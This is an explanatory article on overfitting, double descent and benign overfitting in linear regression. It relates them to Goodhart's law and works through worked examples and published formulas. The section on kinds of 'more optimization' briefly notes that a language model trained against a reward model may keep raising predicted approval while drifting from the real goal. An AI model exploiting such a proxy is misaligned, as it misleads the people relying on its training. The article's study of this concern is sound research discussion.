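# Benign overfitting, double descent and the claim that harder optimization of a proxy eventually hurts

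## Overfitting, proxies and the claim that harder optimization eventually hurts

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. A model overfits when it matches the examples more closely than the underlying pattern warrants. It then reproduces quirks of those examples, such as a mislabelled photograph or a faulty reading, and its predictions on new cases get worse. Statisticians have taught this danger for decades. It is also a common example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimizes it.

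Overfitting has become an awkward illustration of the claim that harder optimization of a proxy eventually hurts. Many modern neural networks (flexible models built from layers of simple computing units) fit every training example and still predict new cases better as engineers enlarge them or train them longer. Researchers discuss this under two names. Double descent is a pattern in which error on new data falls, rises to a peak near the point where a perfect fit first becomes possible, and then falls again. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy data exactly but its error on new data is still close to the lowest achievable.

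This question matters for AI policy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use Goodhart's law to argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimize, because nobody can say in advance where optimizing an imperfect objective becomes harmful. Anyone who reasons this way should be able to explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly and keep improving are not already a counterexample.

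### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

Training error is a model's average error on the examples it was fitted to, and test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent, and the number of parameters is the usual, crude measure of it. In the classical account, a model with too little capacity misses the pattern in the data, so both errors are high. As capacity grows, both errors fall at first, but eventually the model fits the noise as well as the pattern, and test error rises while training error keeps falling. Test error plotted against capacity is therefore U-shaped, and the modeller tries to choose the capacity at the bottom of the U.

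The bias-variance decomposition explains the shape. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, each time with a new training sample of the same size. Bias is the distance between the average of the resulting predictions and the correct value. Variance is the scatter of the predictions around their own average. For squared error, the expected test error is an exact sum:

$$\text{expected test error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

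Noise here means the randomness in the data that no model could predict. Extra capacity lets a model fit the true pattern more closely, which lowers bias, but it also lets the model fit the particular sample more closely, which raises variance.

A case small enough to work by hand shows the trade. Suppose that a quantity equals 2x, and that someone measures it once at each of x = −1, 0 and 1, with a random error of variance 1. Three models are on offer: a constant, a straight line and a parabola. Least squares, the method that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the training data, sets the parameters of each. The test consists of new measurements at the same three positions. These are the averages over all the samples that might have turned up:

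| Model | Parameters | Training error | Bias² | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 4.00 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The test error includes the unavoidable noise of 1. Each parameter adds one third to the variance, which is the variance of the noise divided by the number of measurements. The line's extra parameter removes all the bias, which lowers the test error by many times the one third it adds. The parabola's extra parameter has no bias left to remove, so it makes the predictions worse even though it brings training error down to zero.

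*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's corollary of that trade-off, that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", and describes the view as still widely accepted. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) calls the trade-off a fundamental tenet of learning from data, one that statisticians built into their classical formulas for choosing between models.

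The evidence for a bias-variance tradeoff in neural networks was always weaker than people's confidence in it. Geman and colleagues claimed in 1992 that bias falls and variance rises as a network gains units, and the claim became widely accepted. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) re-examined that paper's plots and found that its neural-network experiments did not support the claim. Geman's group had noticed the mismatch but attributed it to training that had not converged, and kept the claim.

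Longer training, like greater capacity, moves a model along the curve. Training a network consists of many small adjustments, and test error often falls for a while and then rises as the adjustments continue. The standard response is early stopping, in which the modeller sets aside some examples, known as validation data, checks the error on them at intervals, and ends training when that error stops falling, even though training error would keep shrinking. The validation examples must have had no influence on the model, since only such examples give a fair estimate of test error. Reusing them to choose between models can make the estimate less reliable. Someone who tries a thousand models and keeps the one with the lowest validation error has started to optimize the estimate itself, and that model will usually do somewhat worse on new data than its validation error suggests.

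### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's phrasing: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The true objective, or goal, is the quantity we want to be high. The proxy is the measurable quantity we optimize in its place, and the discrepancy is the proxy minus the true objective for a given candidate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which optimizing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. Overoptimization means continuing to optimize the proxy past the point where the true objective peaks.

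Goodhart's law also covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four. The regressional mechanism operates whenever the proxy contains noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score. The student who comes top in an exam, for example, was probably lucky on the day as well as able. The extremal mechanism operates when optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when wind exceeds the design limits of the instrument that measures it and the readings stop predicting the damage. In the causal mechanism, intervening breaks the connection between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises grades without improving learning. The adversarial mechanism requires other people with aims of their own. The usual example, which may be a legend,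 is the bounty that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

These mechanisms differ a good deal in how much harm they can do. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional mechanism as the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. In their simple model of it, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, and strict selection still picks candidates who are better than average, though they fall short of their scores. Whether the harm stays this limited as selection gets stricter depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values.

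### Supervised learning as the optimization of a proxy

Supervised learning, the training of a model on inputs paired with correct answers, fits this vocabulary closely. Let s(h(x), y) be a score for how well the prediction of model h on input x agrees with the correct answer y, with higher scores for better agreement. It could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the squared error with a minus sign. The goal is the expected score over the whole distribution P from which cases come:

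$$G(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,s(h(x),y)\,]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the whole distribution. The modeller has n examples, and optimizes the average score on them:

$$M(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(h(x_i),y_i)$$

Belkin and colleagues use errors instead of scores for the same pair, and identify the mismatch between them as the central difficulty of machine learning. The discrepancy M − G is test error minus training error. It averages zero for a model fixed before anyone sees the data, but tends to be positive for a model picked because it did well on the training examples. In the worked example, it is 0.67 for the constant, 1.33 for the line and 2.00 for the parabola.

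This looks like the regressional mechanism, with the luck of the sample as the noise. The match is imperfect, because regressional noise alone would leave the parabola no worse than the line. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model omits the fact that a richer set of candidates contains more candidates with a large discrepancy, so the noise grows with capacity. They put the typical machine-learning case under the extremal mechanism and attribute it to models that are too simple, such as a low-degree polynomial that fits well in the observed range but fails outside it. Too little capacity, as well as too much, can therefore produce a Goodhart effect.

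Maier and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall into approximation error, estimation error and optimization error. Approximation error arises because no function the model can represent is ideal. Estimation error arises because the function that scores best on average on the sample differs from the one that does so on the distribution. They consider this error the most consequential of the three, since a finite sample replaces the intended objective with a different one. Optimization error remains when training stops short of the best attainable score on the sample, and they give early stopping as an example of practitioners leaving it in place on purpose.

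They list all three terms as nonnegative, which cannot be right for optimization error in general. They define it by comparing the unfinished model with the finished one on the true objective, so it is negative when the unfinished model predicts new cases better, which is exactly when early stopping is worth doing. This mistake matters because, in supervised learning, the claim that "harder optimization hurts" amounts to saying that optimization error is negative. Its sign has to be measured case by case.

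### Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of the law

The best-known statement of a general lesson from overfitting is *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022). He starts from his own work on image classification, where he wants a model with high accuracy on a standard test set. Training on the test set would be cheating, so he trains on other images. Accuracy does not change smoothly with the model's parameters, which makes it unsuitable for training by small adjustments, so he uses a smoother measure of error instead. He is therefore optimizing a proxy objective on a proxy dataset.

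Optimizing a proxy at first improves the goal too, because the two are similar. Later the usable similarity runs out, and the goal stops improving while the proxy continues to improve. This is the ordinary form of Goodhart's law. If optimization continues, the goal often starts to get worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law and says the goal ends up "much worse than if you had done nothing at all." He considers the phenomenon extremely general within machine learning and mostly independent of the choice of goal, proxy or model. He also extends it to society, where he says cash bonuses for scientific publications lead to paper mills.

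The claim that performance on the goal eventually falls below where it started needs much more support than the claim that it peaks and then declines. The worked example shows a decline without such a collapse, since the parabola does worse than the line but still has half the error of the constant. Belkin and colleagues did find a collapse when they trained classifiers of handwritten digits on a fixed number of examples. The version with exactly as many features as examples had no predictive ability, but versions with many more features did better than the best of those with fewer features than examples.

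Sohl-Dickstein's explanation for this complicates his law considerably. He argues that extreme overfitting happens when a model's capacity too closely matches the complexity of the proxy task. A weak model makes only a little progress on the proxy, so it never reaches the point where the proxy and the goal diverge. A very strong model has capacity to spare, so it can satisfy the proxy without behaving strangely elsewhere. A model in between can satisfy the proxy only by behaving in extreme ways everywhere outside the training data, as he illustrates with curves fitted to ten points.

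Two opposite remedies follow. The first is to restrict capacity, which outside machine learning might mean limiting campaign finance or capping the computing power used to train an AI system. The other is to increase capacity until the proxy and the goal no longer conflict. He reports that this works surprisingly well in machine learning, but he does not trust it elsewhere. One of his examples is abolishing all privacy so that everybody can trust everybody, which he calls dystopian, and he thinks it a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals. He adds in a footnote that the laws of physics, rather than size or training data, might limit the capabilities of a sufficiently strong AI system, and that the remedy "may offer no comfort" to a reader worried about misaligned artificial general intelligence.

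His own account of the remedies contradicts the unqualified claim that optimizing a proxy efficiently makes the goal worse. It supports a narrower claim, that the outcome depends on how well the optimizer fits the task. The worry remains that a good fit is unattainable where it matters most.

Another objection, from the other direction, is that Goodhart's law is much broader than overfitting. In overfitting, the discrepancy between proxy and goal comes from chance in sampling. The examples do not change in response to the model, and enough further examples from the same source would eliminate the discrepancy. In the cobra bounty, however, breeders respond to the reward, so a larger survey of cobras from before the bounty would not have revealed the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant make a related point about causal effects, which can occur without uncertainty or mistaken beliefs because the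 intervention itself does the damage. The adversarial mechanism can also occur in supervised learning. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) cites work on classifiers whose subjects alter their own data at test time to obtain a more favourable decision.

Given this objection, neither harm from overfitting nor the discovery that it is often harmless would be good evidence about whether bounties and exam targets backfire.

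### Three things called "more optimization"

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "more optimization", which people use for at least three activities. One is enlarging the model, which widens the set of functions training can choose from. Another is training for longer, which moves further along a path within a fixed set. A third is selecting or searching harder on a fixed score, either by drawing more candidates and keeping the highest scorer or by repeatedly adjusting a system to raise its score. Formal work on Goodhart's law mostly concerns the third. Manheim and Garrabrant model optimization as discarding every candidate whose proxy score falls below a threshold, and Majka and El-Mhamdi study what happens to the goal as such a threshold rises without limit.

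Modern networks seem to contradict the U-shaped curve, both as they grow larger and as they train longer. Belkin and colleagues found that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which zero training error first becomes possible, and that larger models typically reach lower test error than the bottom of the classical U. Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance by training 50 networks of each width on resampled versions of the training data. Both fell as the networks widened. Most of these networks kept training long after reaching 100% training accuracy, and the trend was the same with or without early stopping.

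Researchers disagree about how deep the contradiction with the classical picture goes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes double descent as a striking departure from that picture. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces both double descent and benign overfitting with simple linear models, and concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. The disagreement is over theory, and neither work denies that a model can fit its training data perfectly and predict well.

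A proxy that holds up under a bigger network and a longer training run may not hold up under harder selection or search. In supervised learning, training error cannot fall below zero, so all models that fit every example have the same training error. When a larger one predicts better, the improvement must come from which of the many perfect fits the training method picks, not from a higher score on the proxy. (This is less clear for longer training, because the smoother loss that the algorithm actually minimizes may keep shrinking for a while after training error reaches zero.) A search on a fixed score may have no such limit. When engineers train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences, the predicted approval can keep rising for as long as they continue, and each further gain may reflect progress toward the goal or the discrepancy between predicted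 approval and the goal. The supervised results therefore leave open whether harder selection on a fixed score is also benign.

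## Linear regression with more parameters than data

Sohl-Dickstein illustrates his explanation of extreme overfitting with a small experiment. He takes ten data points, each with one input x and one output y, and fits three models to them. The model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all ten points, but it follows them smoothly. The model with 10 parameters passes through every point but swings wildly in between. The model with 10,000 parameters also passes through every point, but its curve stays smooth, so only the 10-parameter model would be useless for predicting y at a new x.

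All three are linear regressions. A linear regression predicts y as a weighted sum of features, which are quantities computed from the input x. The features can be complicated functions of x, because "linear" refers only to the weights. Here the features are random functions that stay fixed while training sets one weight for each. This setting is simple enough that the test error has an exact formula, which shows where the peak comes from.

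### One exact fit or many

Each data point that a model must match exactly imposes one equation on its weights. Ten equations in four unknowns usually have no solution, ten equations in ten unknowns usually have exactly one, and ten equations in 10,000 unknowns have infinitely many. At the interpolation threshold, where the model has as many weights as data points, there is usually only one exact fit, and it may predict new data badly.

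When a model has as many weights as data points, the exact fit to noisy data is often very bad, as an example with two data points shows. Suppose that y always equals the first feature, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. The first measurement has features (1, 0) and y = 1.0, which is correct. The second has features (1, 0.1) and y = 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. The only exact fit has weights of 1 and 2. The second feature differs by only 0.1 between the measurements, so it needs a weight of 2 to account for the difference of 0.2 in y. For a new case with features (1, 1), this model predicts 3 instead of 1, so a measurement error of 0.2 causes a prediction error of 2.

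If we add a third feature that is unrelated to y and happens to be 0 in the first measurement and 1 in the second, many sets of weights now fit both measurements exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squares keeps the weight of 1 on the first feature and puts about 0.02 on the second and 0.2 on the third. It predicts 1.02 for a new case with features (1, 1, 0) and 1.22 for (1, 1, 1). Adding the unrelated feature improves the predictions because the model can now fit the measurement error with small weights.

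The minimum-norm solution is the exact fit with the smallest weights, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Ordinary training finds it even without a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces training error fastest. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that gradient descent on squared error reaches the minimum-norm solution if all weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. Each step adds a combination of the training examples' feature vectors to the weights, so the weights always remain such a combination. Only one exact fit has that form. Any other exact fit equals it plus a vector at right angles to every training example, which increases the norm without changing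 any prediction on the training data.

Researchers call this an implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among many that fit equally well. The solution it reaches depends on the starting weights, because training doesn't change the part of them that lies at right angles to the data.

### The exact test error

A formula for the average test error at any number of data points n and features p comes from Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. They assume that the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that y is a weighted sum of features plus normal noise of variance s². Let b² be the sum of the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal. The excess test error is the test error minus the unavoidable s². When the model includes every feature that affects y, the average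 excess is

$$
\text{excess test error} =
\begin{cases}
s^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p \le n-2,\\[2ex]
b^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) + s^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p \ge n+2.
\end{cases}
$$

When p is n − 1, n or n + 1, any single training sample still gives a finite error, but samples with very large errors are common enough to make the average infinite. Leo Breiman and David Freedman worked out the first line in 1983, in an analysis that stopped at p = n.

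The two terms in the second line are different sources of error. The first is lost signal. With n data points, training can adjust the weights in only n of the p available directions, so on average the model captures a fraction n/p of the squared signal and misses the rest.

The second term is the error caused by noise. Each data point's feature vector has a part that no combination of the other points' feature vectors can reproduce. The model can fit that point's own noise only through this part, and the shorter the part is, the larger the weights must be. The part's squared length averages p − n + 1, and the reciprocal of the squared length averages 1/(p − n − 1). Summing over the n points gives the formula. In the two-point example, this part of the second measurement's feature vector had length 0.1 before the third feature was added and slightly more than 1 afterwards.

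With 100 data points and s² = b² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Features p | Excess from lost signal | Excess from noise | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 98 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

Noise adds no more error with 1,000 features than with 10, even though only the larger model fits every noisy measurement exactly. But the larger model fails to recover nine tenths of the signal. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1, and every model in the table with more features than data points does worse than that. The error does fall a second time as features are added, but here it only falls back toward 1. The next section covers the conditions under which a model can fit noise harmlessly and still recover the signal.

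A stronger signal helps only a little. Hastie and colleagues study the same problem for large n and p, where only the ratio p/n matters. If b² is at most s², the minimum-norm solution never beats predicting zero. If b² is larger, it does once p/n is high enough. With b² = 4 and s² = 1, for instance, the excess error drops below 4, the error of predicting zero, when p exceeds about 1.33n. It reaches its minimum of 3 at p = 2n, then rises back towards 4. By comparison, a model with a tenth as many features as data points would have an excess error of about 0.11.

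### When the second fall goes below the first minimum

The table holds the total signal fixed while p changes, so ten features determine y in the first row and a thousand do in the last. Normally the features that determine y are fixed, and a modeller chooses how many of the available features to use. A small model then leaves out part of the signal, and the omitted part acts as extra noise.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu also analyse this choice. They plot a case with 40 data points, D = 100 available features, signal strength 1 and noise variance 1/25, where the model uses a randomly chosen subset of the features. According to their formula, the excess error is 1.00 with no features and 1.22 with ten, because ten weak features add more variance than the bias they remove. The error is above 25 at 38 and 42 features. It falls to 0.85 at 80 features and 0.63 at all 100, which is lower than at any size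 below the threshold of 40. They prove that using all D features is best whenever b²/s² exceeds D/(D − n − 1). In this example, the ratio is 25 and the bound is about 1.7.

In this example, the second fall in error goes below the best small model, but that is a weak comparison because the best small model uses no features at all. The result changes when the modeller knows which features matter. Belkin, Hsu and Xu keep the other numbers but make the squared weight of the j-th feature proportional to 1/j², and add the most useful features first. By the formula, excess error is then lowest with 14 features, at about 0.08. Using all 100 still gives 0.63, nearly eight times as much. The classical advice to stop at the bottom of the U is therefore right for a scientist with a few well-understood variables, but wrong for someone with many individually weak features and no way of ranking them, which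 Belkin, Hsu and Xu regard as the usual situation in image and speech recognition.

Hastie and colleagues get the same result in other models. In one, each added feature recovers some of the omitted signal, but less than the feature before it. If b² exceeds s² and this decline is slow enough, the error is lowest beyond the interpolation threshold, though it eventually rises again as p grows. In another, a few hidden variables determine y, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them, so the noise averages out as features are added. Past the threshold, the error keeps falling as p grows, and it is lowest when p is far larger than n.

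*Double Descent* (2024), a statistical analysis of linear models, draws the stronger conclusion that the phenomenon is "really about under fitting, rather than over fitting". On this view, the error falls a second time because the larger models approximate the truth well and the smaller ones did not. That explains why the second fall can go below the first minimum, but it does not explain the whole fall. In the table above, the error drops from 100 to about 1 even though the larger models approximate the truth no better than the smaller ones. Spreading the noise over more weights is enough to bring the error down from its peak.

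### Random features, and the sightings before 2018

Independent normal features are unrealistic. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) restates the double-descent result for them as a well-known theorem, but says they often lack practical use and uses them for teaching. The better test is whether the pattern appears with real data.

In 2018, Belkin and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits using a weighted sum of random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen frequencies and directions across the space of possible images. Training changed only the weights. When several sets of weights fitted equally well, the researchers took the one with the smallest norm. They trained on 10,000 images and varied the number of waves. The norm of the weights and the test error both peaked at 10,000 waves, then fell together as more waves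 were added. The limiting case, with infinitely many waves, did better than every finite version.

The researchers found a similar shape with colour photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts. They also fitted curves to ten data points, as Sohl-Dickstein later did, but their features were randomly placed bent lines instead of waves. The curve with 4,000 features looked smoother than the one with 40, and its weights had a norm of 159, compared with 695 on the same scale. They attribute the second fall to the preference for small weights. A larger model has more candidate fits from which to select one with small weights, and on these data small weights correspond to smooth functions that predict well. Their proof that small-norm exact fits are accurate covers only data without noise.

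These models omit an important part of neural network training, which adjusts the features as well as the weights on them. Hastie and colleagues note that some very wide networks change so little during training that a linear model with fixed random features describes them closely, and gradient descent then finds the minimum-norm solution for that model. They warn that the correspondence holds only when networks change this little, and that learning the features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

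Belkin and colleagues gave the curve its modern name, but others had seen the peak long before. *What causes the test error?* (2020) traces it through papers from 1989 to 1998, several of them by the physicist Manfred Opper, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* also credits Opper with an early account of double descent. *A brief prehistory of double descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter responding to the 2018 work, identifies Robert Duin as the first to publish curves of this kind on real-world data. It also describes an experiment by Marina Skurichina and Duin with a linear classifier that had as many features as training examples. Adding purely random features could improve its performance, just as the useless third feature did in the two-point example.

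Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few people noticed double descent. Classical statistics mostly used small, fixed sets of features, and statisticians working with more flexible models almost always applied some form of smoothing, which hides the peak in test error. Random Fourier features were popular because they saved computation, which they did only when there were far fewer features than examples. The peak is also narrow, so a researcher who tried a few widely spaced model sizes could miss it and conclude that larger models are better.

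### More data can make the predictions worse

Researchers first saw double descent when varying the number of training examples rather than the number of features. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates the first observation to 1989, when researchers saw the error of a minimum-norm linear classifier peak as its training set grew. The older literature calls this "peaking", and it is now called sample-wise double descent.

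The same formula implies that adding data can increase the error. The threshold lies where p equals n, so it can be reached by adding data to a fixed model as well as by adding features to a fixed dataset. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works through a model with 1,000 features, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The exact formula gives an excess error of 0.51 with 500 examples and 0.19 with 900. The error then rises to 1.11 with 990 examples, which is worse than predicting zero, and to almost 10 with 998. Past the threshold it keeps falling, to 0.10 with 1,100 examples and 0.01 with 2,000.

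When there are fewer examples than features, adding examples has two opposing effects. It reveals more of the signal, which reduces bias. But as the number of examples approaches the number of features, each new example is closer to a combination of the earlier ones. The model then has to fit the new example's noise using only the small part that differs from that combination, which makes the weights grow. Nakkiran's average error over 50 simulated datasets at each sample size closely matched the theory.

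This result fits poorly with a simple reading of Goodhart's law. Training error is the proxy, and for any fixed model, extra examples make it a more accurate estimate of the true objective. Yet here the extra examples make the trained model do worse on that objective, even though training drives the proxy to zero both with and without them.

### Whether the peak comes from optimizing too hard

Ridge regression is a remedy that predates the modern name for the problem. It minimizes the squared training error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty makes the weights smaller but the fit to the training data slightly worse. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution.

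Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that a well-chosen λ removes the peak for independent, equal-variance normal features. The best value is λ = ps²/b², whatever the number of examples, and the average excess error is then

$$
\text{excess test error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{s^2}{g_i^2 + p s^2/b^2}\right]
$$

The singular values of the table of training features are g₁ to g_p. Each measures how firmly the data determine the weights in one direction. Near the threshold some are almost zero, which makes the unpenalized fit so inaccurate. The penalty adds a fixed amount to every denominator, so no term can exceed b²/p and the total cannot exceed b², the error of predicting zero. In the worked example with 100 features and 100 data points, the average error is infinite without a penalty and roughly 0.62 with the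 tuned penalty. Adding a data point never lowers the singular values, so more data never increases the average error.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size. When models are fitted to a random projection of the full set of features, larger models are never worse if each uses the best λ for its size. Their experiments suggest that tuned penalties also help random-feature classifiers and image networks. However, they construct a case with non-normal features and uneven noise in which more data can hurt even with the best λ. For normal features with unequal variances, they only conjecture that the peak goes away.

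The best λ depends on s² and b², which are unknown in practice. Hastie and colleagues show that choosing λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the data to test each candidate value, does as well as the ideal choice when n and p are large. They also find that tuned ridge always beats the minimum-norm solution when the features have equal variance. In their model with hidden variables, though, the best penalty shrinks to zero when features greatly outnumber examples, so fitting the data exactly is then the best option.

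Early stopping has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, because weights that start at zero have had less time to grow. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports earlier findings that early stopping removes the peak in both deep and linear networks. These remedies support part of Sohl-Dickstein's argument. Near the threshold there is a strong Goodhart effect, in that driving training error to zero gives far worse predictions than stopping early, and often worse predictions than leaving the weights at zero.

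But optimizing too hard cannot be the whole cause. In the table for 100 data points, the models with 102 and 1,000 features both reach zero training error, yet the excess error is 100 for the first and 1.01 for the second. The difference comes from how many features the model has beyond the number needed for an exact fit. With few to spare, it has to use whatever weights match the noise, however large, while with many to spare it can match the noise with small weights.

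Extra parameters only make solutions with smaller weights possible, and the training method determines whether the model reaches one. In the two-point example, weights of 1, 2 and 0 on the three features fit both measurements exactly but still predict 3 instead of 1. Every bad solution of the smaller model is also available to the larger one, with the same training error of zero. The larger model predicts better only because gradient descent from zero ends at different weights.

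## Noisy data fitted exactly without harm

With many spare features of equal variance, the minimum-norm fit made the noise nearly harmless but lost most of the signal, because it spread both evenly across all directions. A model can fit the noise harmlessly and still keep the signal only if some of its features vary far more than others.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out how unequal the features' variances have to be for an exact fit to noisy data to do little harm. Suppose that a few features vary a lot from one input to the next and determine y, while a great many others vary very little and have no bearing on y. A small weight on a high-variance feature has a large effect on the prediction, so the minimum-norm fit uses those features for any pattern they can explain. They can't match most of the noise, because ten weights, for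 example, can't reproduce a thousand unrelated errors. The fit matches the rest exactly by using the many low-variance features, which Bartlett and colleagues describe as directions "where the label noise can be hidden." A new input has only small values on these features, in a combination unrelated to the training errors, so their effects on its prediction almost cancel.

### Two effective ranks

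Features are often correlated, so the theorem concerns directions in the space of features instead of single features. It is always possible to choose directions that are uncorrelated with one another. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along them, in descending order. (These are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix.) The tail consists of every direction after the k largest. Let A be the sum of the tail's variances and B the sum of their squares. The tail then has two effective ranks:

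$$
r_k = A/\lambda_{k+1}, \qquad R_k = A^2/B
$$

If all the tail's variances are equal, both ranks are the number of directions in the tail. If a few directions dominate, both are much smaller. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives the intuition that a large effective rank means the small variances are roughly equal, so the harm from overfitting can spread evenly over many directions.

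Let n be the number of data points and s² the variance of the noise, and let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. As long as this k is well below n, the noise contributes

$$
\text{excess test error from noise} \;\asymp\; s^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right)
$$

where ≍ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor. The term k/n is the classical price of estimating k weights from n data points, the same price that each parameter of the line and the parabola carried in the first worked example. The term n/R_k is the price of storing n errors in a tail of R_k effective directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so the large tail is necessary as well as sufficient. If no k well below n meets the requirement, the noise costs at least a fixed fraction of s².

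With p equal directions and p much larger than n, k is 0 and R_k is p, so the noise term is n/p, in line with the earlier exact formula. But the theorem also requires the ratio of the total variance to the largest single variance to be small compared with n, so that the signal is preserved. Here that ratio is p, so the condition fails.

These two demands are hard to meet together, because the tail needs many directions but little total variance. Bartlett and colleagues find that few distributions with infinitely many directions satisfy both. If the variances fall as a power of their rank, with a logarithmic correction, they must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The demands are easier to meet when the number of directions is large but finite. Even if the variances of the original features fall very quickly, adding a little independent noise to every feature is enough to meet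 both demands, provided that the features greatly outnumber the data points and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

### A worked example

Take n = 1,000 data points, ten directions of variance 1 that determine y, and a million directions of variance 0.00001 that do not. The tail's variances sum to 10 and their squares sum to 0.0001, so R_k is 100/0.0001, or one million. With k = 10, the noise term is

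$$
s^2\left(\frac{10}{1{,}000} + \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) = 0.011\,s^2
$$

A statistician who knew which ten directions mattered and used only those would have an excess error of about 0.010s². Fitting all the noise in the thousand measurements therefore adds 0.001s² to the excess error.

That number is small because the tail parts of different training inputs are almost at right angles. Each tail part has a squared length of about 10, while the inner product of two different ones is typically only about 0.01. To reproduce an error e in one measurement, the fit adds e/10 times that input's tail part to the weights. This moves the prediction for that input by e and the prediction for any other input by only about 0.001e. In the prediction for a new input, a thousand such shifts with random signs add up, and their combined variance is 1,000 × 0.001² × s², or 0.001s². The weights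 still contain every error, but each one produces a spike in the fitted function at its own training input and has almost no effect elsewhere.

By the same arithmetic, fitting a leftover error e through the tail adds e²/10 to the sum of squared weights. The minimum-norm fit therefore chooses the ten large weights to minimize the sum of their squares plus a tenth of the squared errors they leave behind. Multiplied by ten, this is exactly the objective of ridge regression on the ten large directions with a penalty of 10. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, calls this self-induced regularization and shows that, in general, the penalty is about the sum of the tail's variances. Here the penalty multiplies each of the ten weights by 1,000/1,010, a reduction of about 1%, which adds about a ten-thousandth of the signal's strength to the test error.

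Changing the tail shows how each requirement can fail:

| Small directions | Variance of each | Noise term | Shrinkage of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.011s² | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.11s² | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.011s² | about 50% |

The second row has too few directions to dilute the noise. In the third, the noise is as harmless as in the first, but the tail has so much variance that the model uses it to fit half of the signal.

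Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, drop the original requirement that the inputs have independent components. They show that the fit loses all of the signal that lies in the tail, because it cannot distinguish that part from noise. They also show that when the penalty from the tail is larger than needed and the signal is strong enough, a negative ridge penalty can partly cancel it and improve the predictions. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends the analysis to sorting inputs into two classes, and its results suggest that the same structure in the data is necessary there too.

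### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

More data does not always help in the worked example. The noise term is lowest at about 3,200 data points and rises to about 0.1s² by 100,000, because the same million small directions then have to fit far more errors. Benign overfitting of this kind requires the number of features to stay much larger than the number of examples.

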